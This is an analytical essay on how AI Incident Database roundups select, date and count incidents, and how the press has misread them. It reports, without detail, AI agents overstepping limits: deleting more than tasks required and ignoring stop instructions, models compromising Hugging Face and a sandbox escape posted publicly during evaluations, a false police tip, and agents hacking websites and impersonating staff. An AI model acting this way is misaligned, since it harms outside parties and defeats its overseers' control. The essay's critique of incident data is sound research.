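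In each case the agent could delete far more than the job required. The last case also suggests that telling an agent to stop is a weaker safeguard than limiting its access beforehand.

In the spring, Atherton separated these malfunctions from deliberate misuse, such as malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that stole login details. Two incidents from the summer fit neither description well. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During another evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details on public websites of a way to escape its restricted test environment. The developers were testing their own models, but the effects reached systems outside the tests. Atherton defined the merged summer group to include evaluations as well as attacks, so it covers such cases.

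## What can the counts show, and how have press and researchers used the roundups?

A roundup includes an event only if somebody reports it publicly, an editor or volunteer finds the report, and an editor processes it before the cutoff. Some kinds of harm get through these steps more easily than others. The incidents in a roundup are therefore not a representative sample of AI harms, and if a group of incidents doubles in size, that kind of harm has not necessarily become twice as common.

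### How events get into a batch

Much of the selection happens before the editors see anything. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents in a copy of the database downloaded in March 2025. They warned that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, and that harms nobody has investigated or clearly described are likely to be missing. For example, a jobseeker may never learn that an algorithm rejected them. Only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reached the database, and almost all of those came from reports in English.

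The counts can also depend on which incidents a few people choose to submit. Seven incidents in that copy concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspected that the prominence of police technology might reflect what a small team of editors had submitted.

The number of reports under an incident has a similar weakness. One prolific submitter described stopping the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The 46 reports on the Florida State University shooting therefore partly reflect how long someone searched.

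Repeated failures are another problem for the counts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it rarely makes mistakes. No newspaper will cover each case. An incident that involves many people also adds only one to the total. For example, Incident 711 is a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, and Incident 101 covers all the Dutch families whom the authorities wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

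Incident counts depend heavily on the method used. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, uses data from a news service. In mid-November 2026 it listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, while the AIID's numbering had reached 1828. The OECD also compares its count with the amount of AI news, which the roundups do not do. It notes that incidents have had more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI coverage.

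In the spring 2026 edition, Atherton called the record a fraction of a largely unreported reality and explained that deepfake scams are prominent in the database because they are prominent in the news. In the summer edition, Atherton warned more specifically that readers should not treat three clusters, on Kosovo, autonomous vehicles and older chatbot cases, as measures of how often harm occurred. Readers can use the published lists to estimate how much such clusters affect the counts.

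### What the Kosovo search added

Reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to read the local press more closely. Atherton then searched backwards in time for cases that media outside the country had mostly ignored.

Political manipulation makes up 17% of the summer batch (25 of 148 incidents), but only 8% (11 of 134) without the 14 Kosovo incidents. The political group grew between the spring and the summer, but without Kosovo it would have shrunk from 16 incidents to 11.

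Removing all 14 probably goes too far, because Atherton attributes the cluster only partly to the search. The incident dates can roughly separate the cases that depended on the search from those that might not have. Five date from August to December 2025, and Atherton probably found them by working backwards. The other nine date from 30 April through May 2026, shortly before a vote on 7 June, and editors might have picked up some of them without the search. Excluding the five older cases, the political share is 14% (20 of 143). On these assumptions, the search raised the share by between three and nine percentage points.

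The spring edition has a similar cluster. Nine of its 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and Atherton had been running concentrated searches of Balkan and southeastern European news and fact-checking services. Without those nine, scams fall from 20% of the batch to 13%.

These searches make the counts harder to compare, but they improve the record. Most of the Croatian and Bulgarian cases date from 2024 and had gone unrecorded for more than a year. People who read only English-language news would have seen little sign that scammers were using fake medical endorsements in all four countries. The older cases also help editors interpret new ones. In November 2026 the home page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1819, in which an altered video made the Slovenian surgeon Erik Brecelj appear to endorse a supposed parasite remedy. The source was a warning from Slovenia's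 medical chamber. The spring batch already included advertisements for anti-parasite products, so the Slovenian video looks like part of a wider pattern.

The search produced an unusually detailed record of synthetic media in Kosovo's politics, including fake street interviews and TikTok videos made to look like television news. A researcher could use it to study how such material works in a campaign. The record does not show that Kosovo has a worse problem than countries where nobody has searched as hard.

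### Old incidents in a new batch

Delays distort the counts too. Of the 148 incidents in the summer edition, only 56 have dates between May and July 2026. Another 88 are older, and four have no date. The groups differ widely:

| Editorial grouping | Incident IDs | Dated May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | 25 | 12 |
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 11 |
| Agentic failures and cybersecurity | 11 | 7 |
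| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 7 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 6 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 4 |
| Sexual images | 12 | 3 |
| Policing and institutional decisions | 8 | 3 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbots | 11 | 1 |
| **Total** | **148** | **56** |

The chatbot group is the extreme case, with only one of its 11 incidents dating from the summer. Eight date from 2025, one from June 2024 and one from April 2026. The title of the summer incident, Incident 1591, mentions an AI-generated video but no chatbot. A journalist who wrote that chatbots had caused 11 serious harms that summer would therefore misdate ten of them and might be wrong that the other involved a chatbot.

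A link between a chatbot and a death or an attack often becomes public through a lawsuit or a criminal case, many months after the event. The single summer incident is therefore not evidence that such harms have become rare, and editors may well add more from the same months later.

The rise in incidents involving physical systems also looks different once the dates are included. Only four of the 18 have summer dates.

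Sorting by incident date does not solve the problem. Political manipulation then has the most incidents, but eight of the 12 come from Kosovo. Counts for recent months are also incomplete, as two cases in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) show. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. In late September, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. All three incident dates fall within the three months covered by the summer edition, but it came out on 11 August, before either case was public.

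### "Industrialized plausibility" and superintelligence

Near the end of the February 2026 edition, Atherton writes that the "dominant threat pattern" should be thought of as "industrialized plausibility" rather than superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. Atherton uses the term for cheap, realistic fakes that spread widely where few people check them.

This claim holds up well as a description of harm that was already happening. Atherton presents it as something the batch suggests. Scams were the largest group, and none of the 108 titles describes a superintelligent system. The claim is also useful in practice, because banks and courts can act on it without knowing how capable AI will become. A bank can confirm a payment by calling a known number, and a court can check that cited cases exist. This part of the argument does not depend much on exact percentages,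 since even an unrepresentative collection can show that the same scheme works in many countries.

But a threat can also be something that has not happened yet, and the database can only contain events that have. Suppose an AI catastrophe had a 5% chance of happening each year. The chance of no catastrophe in the roughly four years the roundups have existed would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so a record without one is quite likely even if the danger is serious. If the risk grows as AI systems improve, the early years are even less informative about the later ones.

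Incident counts also don't measure severity. A fake celebrity advertisement that fooled nobody counts as much in a batch as an attack that killed thousands would. Even a correct ranking of threats by number of incidents would not show which one deserves the most attention.

The two labels also leave out a lot. The same batch includes Incident 1263, in which an operator linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for autonomous cyber espionage, and an incident in which a surveillance system reportedly mistook a clarinet for a gun and triggered a school lockdown. Neither incident involves superintelligence or is mainly about persuading people with a realistic fake.

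Harms like the espionage case may be easier to miss than fake advertisements, which need an audience and so leave public traces. A failure inside an AI company can stay unknown until the company looks for it and decides to disclose it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, so no roundup could have counted them earlier. Some fraud is hidden too, because a cloned voice on the telephone leaves little evidence and victims may be too ashamed to report it, so the overall size of the bias is unclear.

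The recent agentic incidents suggest that the balance Atherton described in February could change quickly, and they may also blur the distinction. In Incident 1828, from late October 2026, agents in a safety evaluation reportedly tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. These incidents are not evidence of superintelligence, and critics cited by Ortutay blame many of them on the companies' own security lapses. Atherton's claim fairly summarises what had been common in the reports up to February, but it gives no reason to discount rare or future dangers.

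### One edition in the press

The clearest examples of press coverage also involve the February 2026 edition. In the following edition, Atherton wrote that Aisha Down's February 2026 article in *The Guardian* on industrialised deepfake fraud had used the February edition's analysis.

TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) appeared on 9 February, a week after the roundup. For the roundup, one editor read through a batch of incidents and described the themes that stood out. It lacks what the word "study" suggests: a question and method chosen in advance, cases collected in a way that allows general conclusions, and classification rules that others could repeat. It also makes no comparison with earlier periods or other kinds of fraud, which a reader might expect, especially under a headline about fraud becoming more widespread. The roundup does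 list every incident, so a reader can check the examples.

The article also dates several serious cases involving schools and minors to November 2025 through January 2026, which is when editors added the records. Of the seven school incidents that Atherton cites, only the one in Zacatecas, Mexico, is dated in that period, and the others go back as far as October 2024. The article adds an estimate of British losses to AI fraud that is not in the roundup, and readers could easily attribute that figure to the database too.

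PaymentsJournal, a trade publication, made a more serious mistake when it reported that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" in the three months. The 108 incidents were of all kinds, including a Waymo car that reportedly killed a cat and two academic books with apparently invented references. Only 38 of the titles contain the word "deepfake". Counting other AI-made images and cloned voices would raise that number, but not to a hundred. PaymentsJournal also called investment scams the fastest-growing use of deepfakes. Atherton had called impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch, but gave no growth rate.

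Fraud Intelligence's *Deepfake-enabled fraud is now "default business model", finds AI incident logger* (2026) was more careful. It called the roundup a report and put "default business model" in quotation marks, but "finds" in the headline is still a strong word for an editor's interpretation.

Other journalists have used the database itself. TechRound reported on an analysis by the news site Cybernews, which grouped all 346 incidents that it counted for 2025. Deepfakes accounted for 179 of them, or 52%. This analysis is closer to a study than the roundup is, because Cybernews classified a whole year's entries. But the entries still depend on what the press reported and what editors found, and TechRound noted that the real scale was probably larger.

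The home page of the AI Incident Database lists *Time*, *Wired*, *Newsweek* and several other outlets that have written about the project. The list is evidence of interest in the database as a whole, but it doesn't show that these outlets covered the roundups.

### Research that uses the data

No research paper or official report appears to cite a roundup by title. Searches can miss footnotes, but such citations are rare at most. Researchers have little need for the roundups as data because they can download the full database, including its reports and the names of those involved, and apply their own categories.

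Researchers have found the database's data much more useful than the roundups. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. In April 2025, the AI Incident Database described related work with Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Richards and colleagues used the data to study who responds after an AI system causes harm. They found 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, but only five were official and proactive statements from a developer or deployer. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, schools and legislators rather than the people responsible.

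Richards and colleagues knew that their 962 incidents were not representative, so they compared similar incidents that did and did not get a response rather than estimate how common each harm is. This is a better use of a selective record, but some selection remains because a response enters the data only if someone keeps following the story and submits it.
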